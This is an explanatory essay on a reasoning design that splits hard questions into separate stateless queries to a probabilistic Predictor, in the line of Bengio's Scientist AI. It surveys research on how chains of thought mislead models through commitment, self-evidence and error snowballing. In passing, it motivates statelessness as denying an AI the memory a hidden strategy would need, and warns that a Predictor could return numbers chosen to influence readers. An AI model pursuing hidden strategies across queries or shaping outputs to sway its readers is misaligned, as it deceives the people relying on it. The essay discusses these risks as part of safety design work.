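# Answering from Independent Posterior Sub-Queries Instead of a Free-Form Chain of Thought

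## The proposal and the ideas it uses

Answering from independent posterior sub-queries is a way for a machine to work through a question that is too hard to answer in one step. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, puts each to a probabilistic model of the world in a separate call, and combines the probabilities it returns. The world model keeps no memory between calls, so its answer to one sub-question can affect its answer to another only if some other part of the system passes the first answer along. The usual method, by contrast, is to have a language model write out its thinking as one continuous passage and then give an answer.

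The design draws on research into why language models do better when they reason in writing, and on AI safety work led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the aim of that work as an AI without memory or goals that gives the probability of a statement in light of other statements. He founded the non-profit LawZero to build it.

### How a language model produces text

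A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, attaches it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the slightly longer text. It goes on like this until the network produces a token that marks the end. For a passage of n tokens the probabilities multiply:

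P(t₁, …, tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In every factor after the first, the model's own earlier output appears to the right of the bar with the user's question, and the network receives both through the same input channel.

These are probabilities of words, even when the words make a claim. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts them with the output of the predictor LawZero wants to build. That predictor would take the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and return a number such as 0.05, its estimate of the probability that the sentence is true. A language model given the same sentence returns probabilities for how the text might continue. The difference is greater when one event can be described in many ways. A model may divide its probability among "the gate jammed", "the gate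 got stuck" and dozens of other phrasings, and none of those shares is the probability that the gate jams. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper from Bengio's programme, gives this separation of events from their descriptions as a main reason to compute with statements that are true or false. An ordinary language model can state a probability when asked, but it produces the digits in the same way as any other text.

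A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses a chain-of-thought baseline in which the model receives a question and a cue to think step by step, writes all its steps in a single run, and then answers from the question and the steps. The model therefore writes each step with all the earlier steps in its input.

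### Why intermediate steps help, and what they cost

Writing out intermediate steps can help a model answer a question, even though it adds no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, offer an explanation based on what appears together in the training data. Suppose someone asks about the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name the capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages link "France's capital" to a climate directly. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can combine two associations it has learned well instead of relying on one it has rarely seen.

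In symbols, let A be what is known, C what one wants to know, and B something in between. If B screens off A from C, meaning that A has nothing more to tell about C once B is known, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over every possible value of B.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for variables arranged in a chain, a model trained only on neighbouring pairs gives less biased estimates for distant pairs when it goes through the variables in between. They then trained small language models from scratch on data from artificial networks of 100 variables, holding back pairs of strongly related variables. Intermediate steps improved the estimates for those pairs only when the training samples covered small neighbourhoods of the network. This synthetic setting is very different from one in which a frontier model answers a question about policy or medicine, but the work gives a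 clear account of how intermediate steps could improve estimates.

The same account also explains how a chain of thought can go wrong. The step about Paris helps because every later step depends on it. If the model had written "the capital of France is Lyon", it would have gone on to describe the climate of Lyon, quite possibly accurately. This is an example of self-conditioning, in which a system's later outputs depend on its own earlier outputs as if they were given facts.

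The formula takes a weighted sum over every value of B, whereas a reasoning trace usually writes down one value and continues from it. This difference is subtler than an outright mistake, but it matters more here. Prystawski and colleagues worked around it by averaging ten runs, each with its own sampled intermediate values; a single trace is one such run. Using one value loses little when B is practically certain, as with the name of a capital. When B is uncertain, as with next season's weather, the trace continues as if one value were correct, even though the evidence leaves others possible.

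### Prior, posterior and the terms between them

Five terms recur below and can all be defined using the example of a wet lawn. Suppose it rained on 30 of 100 nights, and the lawn was wet in the morning after 27 of those. On the 70 nights without rain, a sprinkler left the lawn wet 7 times.

| Term | Question | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of rain | How probable is it that it rained last night, before anyone looks at the lawn? | 30/100 = 0.30 |
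| Conditional probability of a wet lawn given rain | Supposing it rained, how probable is a wet lawn? | 27/30 = 0.90 |
| Joint probability of rain and a wet lawn | How probable is it that both are true? | 27/100 = 0.27 |
| Marginal probability of a wet lawn | How probable is a wet lawn, whatever the cause? | (27 + 7)/100 = 0.34 |
| Posterior probability of rain | How probable is rain, now that the lawn turns out to be wet? | 27/34 ≈ 0.79 |

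The joint probability is the prior multiplied by the conditional, 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The marginal is the sum of the joint probabilities for each way the lawn could have become wet, and computing this sum is called marginalization. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is the joint divided by the marginal.

Anyone can work out a posterior on paper when there are only two possible causes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the example of wet grass to show how quickly the calculation grows. Predicting wet grass from rain is easy, but inferring rain from wet grass means summing over every combination of the other things that might have wetted it, including snow, sleet and sprinklers. For questions of any realistic size, nobody can compute the full sum.

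In this design, the posterior is based on all the system's training data, and the prior covers whole theories of how the world works. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a version in which a theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to state it, so a theory ten bits longer than a rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. The data then shift weight towards the theories that made those data likely. To answer a question, an ideal reasoner averages every theory's prediction by weight. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the average keeps that warning in proportion to that theory's weight, whereas a reasoner who picked one theory would drop the warning half the time.

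Nobody can compute that average exactly either, so the design relies on a trained network, the Predictor, to estimate it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses Pₙ(y | x) for the posterior probability of statement y in context x after n observations, and Q(y | x) for the Predictor's estimate of it. The posterior can differ from the actual state of the world because the data are thin or the prior is bad, and the Predictor's estimate can differ from the posterior because its computing power is limited. Separating the sub-queries changes how a system gets from many estimates to one answer, but it doesn't fix thin data or a bad prior.

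### The three steps

The proposal itself is short:

1. Choose the sub-questions, each phrased as a statement that is either true or false. The component that suggests them is the proposer.
2. Put each one to the Predictor in a separate call, and get back a probability. The Predictor is stateless, which means that its output depends only on the query in front of it and on nothing from earlier calls.
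3. Combine the sub-answers into a final answer. The combiner may be a fixed formula, a program or another model.

The proposal aims to keep the benefit of intermediate steps without generating a narrative in which each step builds on the text before it. The system still uses B as a step between A and C, but it estimates the probability of B instead of writing B down and continuing from there.

For example, a dam will overflow in the coming wet season if and only if there is extreme rain (R) and the gate of its spillway, the channel that lets surplus water out, jams (S). Extreme rain has probability 0.2. If it comes, floodwater carries debris into the gate, which then jams with probability 0.5. Without extreme rain, the gate jams with probability 0.05.

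P(R) = 0.2  P(S | R) = 0.5  P(S | not R) = 0.05

The Predictor treats these as three queries and can answer them in any order. The one about rain is a plain query. The other two are conditional queries, which are for the probability of one statement supposing another is true. Supposing R doesn't commit the system to anything, because another call can suppose the opposite. All three numbers are posteriors in the broader sense, since the Predictor's estimates already take its data into account. A forecaster about to look at new satellite images would still call 0.2 the prior.

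A reasoning trace about the same dam might begin by saying that extreme rain is unlikely this season, which is reasonable at a probability of 0.2. It might then discuss how the gate behaves without extreme rain, when it hardly ever jams. Both statements are defensible, but the trace has used a jamming probability of 0.05 when the one relevant to an overflow is 0.5, because the sentence about the gate followed the one about rain. A good trace would avoid this mistake. With separate queries, the call about the gate does not include the remark about rain.

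"Independent" in the design's name refers to the calls, not to the events, which are statistically dependent here because extreme rain makes a jam ten times as probable. A system that asked only "will the gate jam?" would get the marginal probability, somewhere between 0.05 and 0.5, and miss the dependence on rain that makes the dam dangerous. Because the calls are separate, any link between events has to appear inside a query as a condition, or the combiner can't account for it.

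### Published parts and an open question

No single paper seems to propose the whole arrangement under this name, but all its parts have been published. The closest match is the Scientist AI described by Bengio and colleagues, in which an Explainer suggests intermediate statements and a stateless Predictor evaluates and averages over them. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call the Explainer a generator and argue that it need not meet the same safety standard as the part that estimates probabilities. Bengio and colleagues value statelessness mainly for safety, because it leaves nowhere to store the memory that a hidden strategy might need between queries. Using statelessness to stop an argument from reinforcing itself is an extrapolation from their design.

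Separate calls have also been used in practice. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current language models related probability questions, each question in its own single-turn call, and combined the replies by the rules of probability. None of those models had the Scientist AI's training, so the protocol can be run without a purpose-built Predictor. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had earlier tried a looser version, part of an older tradition of splitting problems among isolated workers. Their model broke a question into subquestions, answered each in a fresh context, and then read the collected answers, which were in ordinary prose, to reach a conclusion. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions this scored 81.8%, against 86.0% for a reasoning trace and 79.7% for worked examples with no reasoning, so it kept about a third of the trace's gain over worked examples. The model was of the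 Claude 1.3 generation, and the result may not carry over to current systems, but it suggests that replacing a continuous trace with separate calls can lose some of the benefit of reasoning in steps.

Their procedure also shows why the word "independent" needs to be used carefully. The model answered each subquestion in isolation, but it wrote the subquestions itself, rewrote later ones using earlier answers, and read the whole collection at the end. The dam example looks cleaner because the hard part, choosing to ask about rain and the gate, has already been done. If a proposer asked about the height of the wall and the age of the concrete instead, the system could receive a sound probability for each and still have no way to work out the risk. And if the proposer is a language model, it chooses its questions by generating text one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it.

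Once the Predictor no longer depends on the system's own output, the central question about the design is where else that dependence arises and how much harm it does there.

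## How a written chain of thought conditions on itself

A model's own text can lead it into error in three ways, and fixing one can leave the others in place. In commitment, the model samples a guess and continues as if the guess were certain. In the evidence channel, it draws conclusions from the presence of its own words, as if they had come from the outside world. In error contagion, mistakes already in the text make later mistakes more likely. The first two are easiest to see in small calculations, while what is known about error contagion comes from experiments.

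### Commitment

The dam overflows only if extreme rain comes (probability 0.2) and the gate jams (probability 0.5), so the correct probability of an overflow is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Suppose a model has these exact probabilities and writes a trace that first states whether extreme rain will come, then gives the probability of an overflow. Because the model samples the first statement in proportion to its probability, the trace says that extreme rain will come 20% of the time.

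| What the trace states | Share of traces | Overflow probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme rain comes | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| No extreme rain comes | 0.8 | 0 |

Mean: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.10

Variance: 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.10)² = 0.04

Standard deviation: √0.04 = 0.20

The average answer across traces is correct, but no single trace gives it. Four users in five are told that the dam is safe, and the fifth is told of a risk five times too high. If the trace also settles whether the gate jams, its answer is 1 in a tenth of the runs and 0 in the rest. The mean stays at 0.10, but the standard deviation rises to 0.30. Fixing more intermediate values can widen the spread of answers but never narrow it.

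The last number in a trace is the answer to a narrower question than the user asked, such as how likely an overflow is assuming no extreme rain.

An exact reasoner's average over sampled traces approaches the full weighted sum as the number of traces grows, because each intermediate value appears in proportion to its probability. Conditioning on one's own sampled values is the correct way to draw samples from a joint distribution. The theorem of Prystawski and colleagues also concerns the average over sampled values and does not bound how far a single trace may deviate from it. Averaging ten traces about the dam would cut the standard deviation to about 0.06 but take ten times the computation.

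That defence depends on sampling. Under greedy decoding, a common setting in which the program always takes the most probable token, every trace about the dam may contain the statement that no extreme rain comes. Each trace then ends at 0, so the average of a thousand traces is also 0.

A model tends to commit to one value of a variable when it writes a trace, but it doesn't have to. It can write that extreme rain has probability 0.2, work through both cases and arrive at 0.10. To do this, the model must be able to put its own probabilities into words and keep track of the cases, whose number doubles with each yes-or-no variable.

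Multiple-choice tests give some evidence that a model commits to what it has already written. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that reasoning before answering raises the probability a model gives to the option it picks, especially when that option is wrong. Among wrong answers, confident ones far outnumbered hesitant ones. Commitment would produce this pattern, but so would a persuasive bad argument in the trace.

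### Evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that a model trained to predict what people do will, once it starts to act itself, mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. For example, seeing a colleague who has checked the forecast take an umbrella is a reason to expect rain, but you learn nothing about the weather by picking up an umbrella yourself without checking.

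The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The model learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and that the box the expert opens holds the prize with probability 1.

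Now suppose the model chooses the box instead of the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it samples a box at random, then uses the same learned probabilities to predict the contents. It predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2, because it conditions on its own random choice as if someone who knew the prize's location had made it.

The correction is to distinguish observing a value from setting it. Here θ is the location of the prize and a is the box opened. In causal inference notation, do(a) means that someone set a without regard to θ.

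If a is observed, the posterior is P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / P(a), which is 1 if the prize is in box a and 0 otherwise.

Set: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2.

An observed choice is evidence about its causes. When the model sets the choice without knowing θ, the choice is not evidence about θ, so the model can learn about the prize only from what happens afterwards.

Averaging over many runs can correct the model's estimate of the world while leaving it far too confident in its own output. The model opens each box half the time and is sure each time that the prize is there, so on average it gives each box a probability of 1/2, which is right. But in every run it is also certain that it has opened the correct box, so its average confidence in that choice is still 1, although the right figure is 1/2.

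Ortega and colleagues carry the argument over to language models. There θ stands for whatever the human writers knew and did not put on the page. Suppose a person supplies the first and third words of a text, the model supplies the second, and the model must predict the fourth. An ordinary model in effect infers θ from all three words:

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(θ)

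The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The correct version omits the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁), because the model generated x₂ without access to θ. A plain next-token predictor cannot omit it, because it has learned to treat all tokens alike. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that cannot identify a research paper's author, guesses "Maxwell", and then continues from a text that names Maxwell as the author. The model treats its own guess as evidence, because people who name an author in writing have usually looked the name up.

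The dam shows how this differs from commitment. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers who have seen satellite images write "extreme rain looks unlikely" before 95% of the seasons without extreme rain and 20% of the seasons with it. A reader who comes across the sentence should lower the probability of extreme rain from 0.2 to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05.

A model with no images may write the same sentence to express its own estimate of 0.2. If it then reads the sentence as if an engineer had written it, its probability of an overflow falls from 0.10 to 0.025 without any new evidence. Fact-checking the sentence would not reveal this error.

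The effect can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a model playing five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The model has learned from an expert who picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model picks machine 3 first and treats that choice as evidence, its probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 0.20 to 0.60. If the machine then pays nothing, the probability falls to 0.33, which is still higher than before the model played. If the model doesn't treat its choice as evidence, the same loss lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.08. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three 20-round runs where it conditioned on its own choices. In the three runs with the correction, it was playing the best machine nearly all the time by the end.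 Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation above makes the result unsurprising.

The delusion disappears when the training text doesn't depend on hidden knowledge, and it is small when the prompt already reveals that knowledge. For example, a model given a paper's title page doesn't need to infer anything from its own guess, but a model asked about an obscure paper without any other context can still treat its guess as evidence.

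Training can also weaken the delusion. Douglas and colleagues proved for a simplified decision problem that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results eliminates the delusion, and they saw it shrink in small models trained on simple games. Such data includes how the model's guesses turned out, so the model can learn how reliable they are. Today's assistants are trained heavily on their own output. The argument of Ortega and colleagues therefore applies in full to a purely predictive model, and how much of the effect remains in a current assistant is an empirical question.

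In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He placed a Yes or a No in the model's own earlier turn, in reply to a question such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about the same thing. The two versions of the conversation differed only in that one token, which moved the probability of answering Yes to the later question by 0.06 to 0.22 on average in 21 of the models, and by 0.71 in the smallest Qwen3 model.

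However, in 15 of the 19 models with instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, an earlier Yes made a later Yes less likely for most pairs of questions. Logic may explain some of this, since anyone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But logic cannot explain a result from a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. When Armstrong changed the model's standing instructions from those of a survey respondent to those of an assistant, the share of pairs in which Yes encouraged Yes rose from 12% to 81%. The same earlier answer tended to have opposite effects depending on who was supposed to be speaking, which is roughly what the evidence account predicts.

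Armstrong also removed most of the effect by suppressing a single direction in each model's activations. This suggests that developers might reduce self-conditioning inside a model instead of splitting its work into separate calls. In some models, however, the edit also changed answers to questions asked on their own. Armstrong inserted the earlier answers himself and switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, so the results cover short exchanges, not long reasoning traces.

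### Error contagion

Text also contains clues to its author's competence. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a three-round card game. Playing diamonds three times always wins, opening with hearts wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a diamond opening wins only a quarter of the time, because most of them don't play diamonds in both remaining rounds. A model trained on those players and asked to play like a winner therefore opens with hearts two-thirds of the time. It could have completed the winning sequence itself, but it predicts its own later moves from the skill of the players it learned from. By the same logic, many mistakes in a text are evidence that its author will make more.

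*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator with a certain background ever existed, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began with Yes or No more than 95% of the time, before any working, and average accuracy was only 39.87% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4. The models then defended their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime, then claimed that it equals 13 × 745.

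Zhang and colleagues asked each model about each of its false claims in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%. This is close to a direct test of the case for separate calls, since only the text surrounding the claim differs. However, the correct answer to the checking question was usually No, so any bias towards No would inflate the figures.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering, and error rates fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its trace contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. Current models usually reason before they answer, so the 2023 error rates are out of date, but a model can still make its first mistake halfway through a trace.

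In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated contagion with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt lists five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds correctly to the total it last stated, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake does not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tried were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy per turn then declined. Qwen3-32B, the best of them, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

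To test whether the growing length of the input could explain the decline by itself, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a controlled share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. After an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn, though less so for larger models. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, and larger size did not prevent this. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse as the errors increased. In the ordinary task, taking a majority vote over several samples in each turn helped only slightly, as one would expect if all the samples were generated from the same flawed history.

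Developers train thinking models to write a long private trace before each answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue a text in the same way. The software also deletes the trace from each finished turn, so the model works on every turn more or less afresh. The traces they inspected did not refer back to the earlier totals. Gemma 3 models that used ordinary chain of thought, with the worked steps kept in their history, still became less accurate as the errors in that history increased. Models without thinking did better when they could see only the most recent turns.

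If the fresh start is the main reason, the result supports separate calls. But the errors in this experiment were in earlier turns, before the trace began, and it is easier for a model to ignore an old mistake than to notice one in the argument it is building.

Newer models vary in how well they resist errors in their input. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared success rates on spatial puzzles with and without two wrong answers in the model's earlier turns. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. A low correlation means that success on a puzzle doesn't reliably predict success on the same puzzle after wrong answers, but it doesn't measure how far accuracy fell. Recognizing an error may not be enough to resist it, since *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that a wrong draft in the input could lower a model's performance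 even after the model had judged the draft incorrect.

### Carrying on from a wrong step

Two studies put an error inside the trace. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, collected problems that a model had solved correctly in several written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B produced 21,238 continuations. It ignored the altered step and still reached the right answer in 45.3% of them, pointed out the problem and recovered in 26.9%, and reached a wrong answer in 27.8%.

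The share of wrong answers varied greatly by model and task across GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning problems).

| Wrong answers after one altered step | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, trained to reason | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

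On Gemma, the same kind of numerical change that hardly mattered in GSM8K led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time in multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Early errors did more damage than late ones, with 33.5% of answers wrong after a change a quarter of the way through and 22.5% after a change at three quarters. The model is more likely to follow a bad step on hard problems, where it most needs its trace, than on easy ones, which it can often solve without it.

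Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. Another model classified the successful continuations by whether they ignored or corrected the error, and the split changed enormously with the wording of its instructions. The wrong-answer category is much more stable, but when people checked a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, they found that 24% of continuations followed the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The order of the three tests stayed the same.

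Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, ran a similar test on seven models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, a separate large model introduced an error, and the original model finished the solution without being told about the change. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Model | No error | Error in its own opening |
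|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

R1's score fell even less on harder competition problems, from 91.9% to 90.0%. QwQ, also a reasoning model, scored only 24.0% on GSM8K when the flawed opening came from a different model. Silver and colleagues suspect that QwQ's self-checking depends on text in its own style.

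The two studies' Gemma results are hard to reconcile. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reached the right answer 96% of the time after an error in Jia and Mu's version of GSM8K, while a larger Gemma 2 did so only 12% of the time in Silver and colleagues' version. Differences between the errors probably explain much of the gap. Jia and Mu changed numbers by a formula, which by default doubled a number and added three. This can produce odd figures that a model can easily overwrite. Silver and colleagues had a large model write the errors, some of which changed the meaning of the problem, such as turning "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5". Neither kind is quite like the mistakes a model makes unprompted, which are by nature probable under that model.

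Even so, R1's results show that a strong reasoning model can usually recover from an error in its own trace. Recovery relies on the same access to earlier text that lets errors spread. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.3 70B continues from a line that gives an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, points out that the problem says 1.2, and recalculates. It could do this because both the wrong figure and the original problem were in its input.

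## One sub-query answered from the posterior alone

### What goes in and what comes out

A call to the Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns only a number, Q(y | x). For the dam, y might be "the spillway gate jams in the coming wet season" and x might be "extreme rain comes in the coming wet season". The Predictor would then return something like 0.5.

Bengio and colleagues define the Predictor as a function from pairs (x, y) to numbers strictly between 0 and 1, stored to a fixed number of binary digits. Both x and y are statements or combinations of statements built with "and" and "not". In practice y would be short and x would be a list of conditions. Each statement has to be true or false of the world, which rules out "Hello!" and "Red is the best color". Adding context makes them usable, since "Yoshua said hello" is either true or false.

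The number is an estimate of the posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(x and y and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ stands for the n training observations. Take all the possible worlds that match the data and in which x is true, and weight them by the prior. The posterior is the share of that weight on worlds in which y is true as well.

The formula gives no answer if x contradicts itself or the data, because the denominator is then 0 and no number is more correct than any other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats this as a safety problem, since a network that can return any number without penalty could return one that influences whoever reads it. A system that supposes many combinations of statements can easily produce a contradictory one by accident, so it has to check queries for consistency.

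The Predictor is stateless, so it keeps no writable memory between queries. In the 2025 paper, each query goes to a "fresh instance", so two identical calls give the same result. Any working state the network uses to read a long input starts from scratch each time. The trained weights carry over but stay fixed. If a released prediction has consequences, developers may record them in a larger dataset for a later training run, but the current Predictor doesn't change.

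### Facts and records of claims

Most training data is text that people wrote, and much of it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues would therefore convert every source into one of two kinds of record before training. A factual observation is a measured value, a program's output, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the venue and date. One of their examples records the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true because the Society did make the claim. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio classifies even claims in scientific papers as communication acts, along with tweets.

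Users can then ask how probable it is that someone would write a sentence X, or how probable it is that X is true. A sub-query needs the second probability, but outside science and mathematics the training data would contain few factual observations from which to learn it. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, the design therefore requires the proposer to include "X is true" among the possible explanations, along with others such as the author's intentions. To explain why someone wrote X, the Predictor then has to assign a probability to X itself, and training adjusts that probability too.

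Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be good explanations because one fact can account for many records. If a compound has a certain property, this explains what many chemists have written about it in different places. Bengio and colleagues list this expectation as an assumption that needs testing. People also copy one another's mistakes, so a shared source can explain agreement about as well as a fact.

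The dam example shows why the two kinds of record matter for self-conditioning. The table reuses the invented figures for engineers who have seen satellite images.

| Context x | Probability of extreme rain | Probability of an overflow |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| An engineer who had seen the images wrote "extreme rain looks unlikely" | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| A language model without the images wrote the same sentence | 0.2 | 0.10 |
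| Extreme rain does not come | 0 | 0 |

When a language model reads the bare sentence in its own trace, nothing in the text shows which of the last three rows applies. The Predictor's query format requires the query's writer to choose one.

### Supposing a statement and asserting it

The last row of the table is a supposition, which lasts for only one call. The question states the supposition explicitly, so the answer is conditional on it. "The probability of an overflow is 0 if no extreme rain comes" is correct even if extreme rain does come. By contrast, when a reasoning trace asserts that no extreme rain will come, that sentence stays in the input and the final answer depends on it.

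Within the call, however, the Predictor gives a supposition its full weight as evidence. Supposing that the gate jams raises the probability of extreme rain from 0.2 to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71,

because most jams happen in extreme rain. This is the right answer to the conditional query. But suppose a system guessed that the gate would jam, entered the guess as x, and reported 0.71 as its forecast of extreme rain. It would have made the same mistake as the model that opened a box at random and was then certain of finding the prize. The query format prevents this only if the words "supposing the gate jams" stay attached to the 0.71 until the combiner has dealt with them.

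The system's own published predictions need a different kind of condition. Bengio and colleagues, citing Ortega and colleagues, require the Predictor to treat a released prediction as something the system set, written with the do( ) notation. Adding "the system released the forecast q" to a query in this notation may change the probabilities of future events, since people may act on the forecast, but it must not change the probabilities of past events. The Predictor would have to learn this from training examples in the same notation, including small artificial situations in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts.

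### A direct answer and a slower one

The Predictor can compute Q(y | x) in two ways. One is to answer directly, in a single pass through the network. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a person's quick intuitive judgement, and warn that such answers may be inconsistent with one another and unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

The slower answer uses intermediate statements:

1. The proposer suggests a small set of statements relevant to the query, possibly with a graph showing which depends on which.
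2. The Predictor gives the probability that each one is true, and a program draws "true" or "false" at random with that probability.
3. The Predictor gives the probability of y in the light of those values.
4. The program repeats this with new draws, and with other sets of statements, and returns the average.

A proof sketch can serve as the intermediate material. It may be easier to judge whether each step of the sketch holds than to judge directly whether a conjecture follows from some axioms.

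The slower answer brings back some self-conditioning, because the Predictor's outputs shape its later ones while it works on a query. Statelessness only stops them from reaching the next query. For an overflow, the proposer might suggest the statement "extreme rain comes." A single draw then has a standard deviation of 0.20, the same as a single reasoning trace about the dam, and averaging a hundred draws reduces it to 0.02. Two identical slow calls may return slightly different numbers unless the program reuses the same random draws.

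The program also differs from a reasoning trace in that it passes along the truth values of explicit statements instead of prose, so the tone and competence of earlier text can't affect later answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also calls for explanations that are short, that reduce the uncertainty of the answer, and whose statements are jointly probable. One can check joint probability for statements but not for wording. The system can return the statements along with the number, so a person can query any of them separately.

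### Commitment, evidence and error contagion

When used directly, a single stateless query removes all three ways a model's own text misleads it. This is an inference from the design, not a claim by its authors.

A model commits to a guess only if it samples one and treats it as settled in later steps. A direct answer of 0.2 for the probability of extreme rain leaves both possibilities open, and the model call about the gate includes neither the 0.2 nor any statement derived from it.

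Because the earlier output isn't in the input, the Predictor can't treat it as evidence. If a query has to mention something the system produced, the format can represent it truthfully, either as a record of who said it or as a value the system set.

Error contagion depends on earlier mistakes being visible in the text, and a fresh call has none. A Predictor that worked as intended would resist contagion even if it saw such mistakes. They are evidence about the author's competence, which matters a great deal for continuing a page of text but has little bearing on whether a gate in a particular dam will jam.

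Ordinary language models provide some evidence that a fresh context helps. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims in a new session. But a fresh call can't repair an earlier mistake that the query leaves out. Llama 3.3 70B corrected the wrong overtime rate because its context contained both the mistake and the original problem. A stateless Predictor asked about the next step would have neither unless the query included them.

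### Errors that every call shares

Ten calls to one Predictor all use the same weights, which came from the same data and prior, so they don't amount to ten separate opinions. Asking the direct question again gives the same number, and repetition therefore can't reveal an error as it might among ten human forecasters.

Suppose most of the Predictor's records about the dam's region come from unusually dry decades with little debris in the rivers. It estimates the probability of extreme rain as 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the probability of a jam given extreme rain as 0.25 instead of 0.5. The system multiplies the two and gets 0.025, a quarter of the correct 0.10. Neither call included the other's answer, but both estimates were too low because they relied on the same unrepresentative records. If the errors had been unrelated, one estimate might have been too high and partly cancelled the other's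 error. If the system multiplied five estimates, each half its correct value, the product would be 1/32 of the correct value.

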